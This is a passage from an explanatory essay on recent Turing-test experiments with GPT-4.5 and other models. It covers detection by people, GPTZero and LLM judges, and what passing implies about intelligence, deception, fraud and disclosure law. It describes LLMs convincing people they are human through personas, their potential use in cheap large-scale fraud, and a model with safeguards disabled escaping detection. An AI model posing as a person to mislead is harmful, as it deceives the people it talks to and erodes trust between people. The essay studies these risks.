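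Software can detect differences between human and machine text that people misread or overlook. Hager and colleagues gave the paired transcripts from the five-minute games to GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text. It picked out the human in 89% of pairs and did about as well with the persona as without it. The original interrogators were right in 69% of the no-persona games in this set, but in only 40% of the persona games. The detector's success doesn't count against a pass, since Turing's interrogator is a person without a detector.

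Jones and Bergen also point out that if two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the other was less human. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembles an unusually convincing person. But every game in these experiments paired a person with a machine, so Jones and Bergen have no data on how often the most convincing people would beat other people.

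Turing's wording supports Jones and Bergen's claim. His comparison with the man-woman game sets a minimum success rate for the machine but no maximum. Human imitators can also exceed 50%, as the men did in the game Temtsin and colleagues ran, where they fooled the interrogator 21 times out of 37, or 57%. A 73% success rate therefore passes by Turing's standard, although calling it "indistinguishable" is misleading.

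The comparison was also uneven, because only the machine had a tested persona to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the persona too.

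## What passing shows about intelligence, deception and social risk

Even if GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa did pass Turing's test, we could not conclude from their win rates alone that they are intelligent, that they are deceivers or that they threaten society by posing as people.

### Turing's argument from behaviour

Turing argued that if people cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do. Turing wrote that people normally avoid doubting other minds by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and his argument implies that they should extend this convention to a machine that behaves equally well.

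The argument depends on the interrogator asking searching questions. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which reveals whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. A machine that could answer this well on any subject would have a strong claim to understanding. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so GPT-4.5 passed an easier examination than the one Turing described.

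Some writers draw the stronger conclusion anyway. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* that the website Conffab reposted, opens with Turing's question of whether machines could show the flexible, general competence of human thought, and says the answer looks like "yes". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* is more cautious, accepting that the test as first conceived can count as passed but treating this as one piece of evidence among many. Jones and Bergen agree that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

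### Gullible judges

Marcus argues that the Turing test measures human gullibility. In his view, ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5 with its persona all exploit people's tendency to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. Goostman changed the subject or made a joke when it couldn't handle a question, and Marcus thinks its techniques contributed nothing lasting to AI. He would be more impressed by a machine that could follow four seasons of a television drama and explain who is lying to whom.

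*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) gives an example of how little a program has to do. Someone chatted with ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Towards the end, the program repeated an earlier remark that happened to fit the new context. The user responded, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the new idea about the play was their own.

Jones and Bergen concede part of this objection, since ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games. But the ELIZA effect, a general tendency to see humanity in text, cannot alone explain a 73% win rate, because it would help the human witness as much as the machine.

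Jones and Bergen go further and argue that a machine cannot pass through superficial tricks alone, because it must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That claim is too strong. If interrogators choose mainly by style, a machine can win by having the more convincing style, however shallow. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled from 36% to 73% when the researchers told it to adopt a character and use slang, and a gain in intelligence can hardly explain that increase. Marcus is therefore right that the score is weak evidence of intelligence. However, the interrogators may have erred more because they relied on cues that no longer distinguish people from machines than because they were gullible.

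### Behaviour and what produces it

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised the more fundamental objection that even flawless behaviour would not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply. It would pass any test of that length, but the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

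Nobody could build such a machine. If an interrogator had a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, a typical five-minute game, with about four messages from the interrogator, would require stored replies for 10²⁴ conversations. A 15-minute game, with about 11, would require 10⁶⁶. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because that possibility shows that the same behaviour can have very different causes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the more general point that a system could reach humanlike judgments through entirely non-human internal representations.

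Block's argument shows that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open whether LLMs are intelligent, because they compose replies to messages that nobody anticipated. To settle that question, researchers would need to study how the models work internally or how they handle unfamiliar problems, and a short chat offers little evidence about either.

Rapaport thinks the judge of a Turing test doesn't need to inspect an LLM's internal statistics, since people don't inspect each other's neurons before calling someone intelligent. He compares this judge to the judge of a cooking competition, whose verdict depends partly on personal taste. He thinks it matters less what intelligence "really is" than whether people consider a system intelligent, because they may then trust it too much.

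He distinguishes between credulous judges, who accept a system at face value after an ordinary conversation, and incredulous judges, who are experts probing for weaknesses. He argues that LLMs have convinced the first group but not the second. He lists 18 requirements that an expert might set, such as acting on one's own initiative, revising beliefs and caring about truth. He admits that models are improving so quickly that they may already meet some of the requirements he says they fail. Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall between his two groups. They knew that one witness was a machine and tried to identify it, but the researchers had not recruited experts, and most of the questions were about everyday life.

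Rapaport's account describes the everyday use of chatbots better than it describes this experiment. The interrogators had to decide which witness was human, and they did not simply pick the one that seemed more intelligent. Some chose a witness because it didn't know something.

### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen also interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than intelligence. It measures humanlikeness only indirectly, because verdicts depend on what interrogators expect of people and machines. In 1950, a lack of intelligence probably seemed the main obstacle to passing for human, so Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Computers now excel at both, and interrogators look for other differences, such as personality and tone. A machine still needs some intelligence to follow a conversation, but intelligence alone won't make it seem human.

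Knowledge can even count against a witness. When interrogators cited ignorance as a sign of humanity, their verdicts were among the most accurate. The witness who seemed to know less in those games was usually the real person, so this does not mean the models won by feigning ignorance.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, found that how well AI systems imitated people had little to do with how well they scored on conventional measures of performance. The study's 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the example of two programs that write captions for images. GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to tell from a person's. The researchers also suggest that technical questions about chemistry or physics can expose a chatbot, because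 it discusses them easily and most people cannot.

If the test rewards humanlikeness, passing it is a questionable goal for AI developers. As *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts, the researchers Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble". They wanted computers to amplify human abilities instead of mimicking them.

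### Two meanings of deception

Jones and Bergen's experiments directly measured how well LLMs can deceive in the sense of causing someone to believe something false. They did not test whether LLMs deceive in the stronger sense of choosing to mislead someone for their own ends, because the researchers told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and the models had no separate goal that lying could serve.

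ELIZA illustrates the difference. It caused a false belief in nearly a quarter of its games, although a set of keyword rules has no goals of its own. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had an LLM imitate the study's lead author in chats with his friends. Their prompt described his personality and writing style but never mentioned deception, an interrogator or a way to win. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion. The researchers had planned the deception, and the model only had to write like the lead author.

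A Turing test doesn't show whether a model deceives on its own initiative. To test that, researchers would have to give the model a task without telling it to lie, make honesty an obstacle to the task and watch what it does. Passing does suggest that if a model tried to pose as a person, many people would not notice in a short conversation.

### Fraud, persuasion and longer relationships

A fraudster with a motive to deceive can leave the conversation to an LLM. The experiments suggest that the LLM could get through a first exchange of messages with a stranger without being detected. Real targets may be easier to fool than the interrogators, who knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues note that people in ordinary conversations tend to believe that others are who they claim to be.

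But fraud succeeds only if the victim also hands over money or a password, and persuasion only if someone changes their mind. Jones and Bergen measured neither outcome, and their interrogators lost nothing by choosing wrongly. An LLM's main advantage over a human fraudster may be that it can hold many conversations cheaply. Each call to the model in Wellyanto and colleagues' system cost 3.9 cents, even though the prompt included long extracts from the author's old messages.

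A relationship that lasts for weeks demands more of the machine, which has to remember what it has claimed and may be asked for a phone call or a meeting. The longer tests that Jones and Bergen propose would better show how well models could sustain a fraud. Extra messages did not help interrogators in the 15-minute games, but in live tests of another LLaMA model, Zhang and colleagues found that people got better at detecting the machine with more exchanges.

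### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people". When forged banknotes become common, people start to distrust genuine ones, and Dennett feared that counterfeit people would damage trust between real people in the same way. He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, as they do with forged money.

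Jones and Bergen adopt Dennett's term and add further worries. People might spend more time with simulated companions and less with real ones, much as social media has replaced some of the contact it imitates. The companies or governments that control these companions could then influence users' opinions and behaviour.

The experiments support only the starting point of this argument, that an LLM can replace a person in a short chat. They include no data on friendship or political opinion, so the rest is a forecast. There is some evidence, though, that people already have trouble recognising other humans. Whenever GPT-4.5 won a game, the interrogator had mistaken a real person for a machine. Judges in Zhang and colleagues' study labelled conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time, compared with 57% for conversations between two AIs.

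Rapaport, by contrast, thinks it is more important to examine what a message claims than to know who or what wrote it, because people also make mistakes and tell lies. This is good advice for a question about tax law but less helpful for a love letter, whose value depends largely on who wrote it.

### How well people and software detect AI

Jones and Bergen expect the worst harms where people don't realise they are talking to an AI, and they suggest researchers study whether people can learn to tell AI from humans. Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, but accuracy improved only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. They also tested 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising AI responses but no better at recognising human ones.

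In their much larger main study, they collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six language and vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judges saw a finished response or conversation and could not ask questions. On conversations, human judges correctly labelled people 66% of the time and machines 47%, for an average of about 57%. A simple classifier that saw only one sentence at a time scored 65% and 67%.

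The classifier had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on labelled examples. When they gave it only as many examples as people saw in the feedback experiment, it did about as well as people on conversations. Many of the AI systems were old, so these figures may not apply to current models.

Hager and colleagues also tested newer LLMs as judges by giving each one pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asking which conversation in each pair was with the human witness.

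| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The two LLMs almost always identified a machine without the persona, but were close to chance when it had the persona. Some smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored below 50% overall. GPTZero, the statistical detector that scored 89%, remained accurate against machines with the persona but recognised ELIZA in only 59% of the pairs that included it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. ELIZA's text lacks the statistical patterns of LLM text, so such a detector can miss a machine that is obvious to a reader.

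All these judges knew that exactly one conversation in each pair involved a machine. Outside an experiment, people usually have a single conversation and no such guarantee. When GPTZero classified conversations one at a time, its accuracy was 77%. Suppose a dating site used a detector that classified both people and bots correctly 77% of the time, and that 5% of the site's accounts were bots. The detector would flag 3.9% of all accounts correctly and 21.9% wrongly, so about 85% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

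Imitating a particular person is a different challenge, because friends know how that person talks. Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and gave it access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of the lead author's conversations. They added a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the machine over another friend who was imitating him. When the machine played against the author himself, they chose it in 7 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study does not establish whether the machine was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

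Some friends noticed that the machine exaggerated the author's habits, for instance by using too many emojis or repeating "Yo bruh". It also failed to respond to a mention of a bachelor party in New Orleans that he had attended. Shared memories were less useful than usual because players discussed a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so that they couldn't identify the machine by asking about a birthday present. Someone who receives a suspicious message from a friend can ask that kind of question.

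### What disclosure can do

Disclosure rules reduce the need for detection by making companies identify their AI systems. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious.

Such a rule works best for businesses that want to operate legally, such as a shop whose customers might otherwise mistake its customer-service chatbot for an employee. It would not address every concern about counterfeit people, because someone can know that a companion is artificial and still prefer it to human company.

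A fraudster can leave out the notice, and safeguards inside a model are not a reliable substitute. In Zhang and colleagues' live tests, judges identified GPT-3.5 every time, possibly because it sometimes declined a question by saying it was an AI. When the researchers used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, judges sometimes failed to identify the machine, although the change of model may also have contributed. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run a model whose weights are public and give it any instructions.

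Disclosure is also complicated when an AI handles a real person's messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. Critics objected that the other person in a conversation is not told when a user connects their shared history to ChatGPT. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to notify the other person and let them refuse.

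A disclosure law can give authorities grounds to punish deliberate impersonators after the fact, but it cannot ensure that they disclose their use of AI. It might even help them if people come to assume that any message without an AI label is from a human. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a takedown procedure for unauthorised imitations, modelled on copyright notices, and ways for platforms to verify that an AI agent has permission to act for the person it represents.
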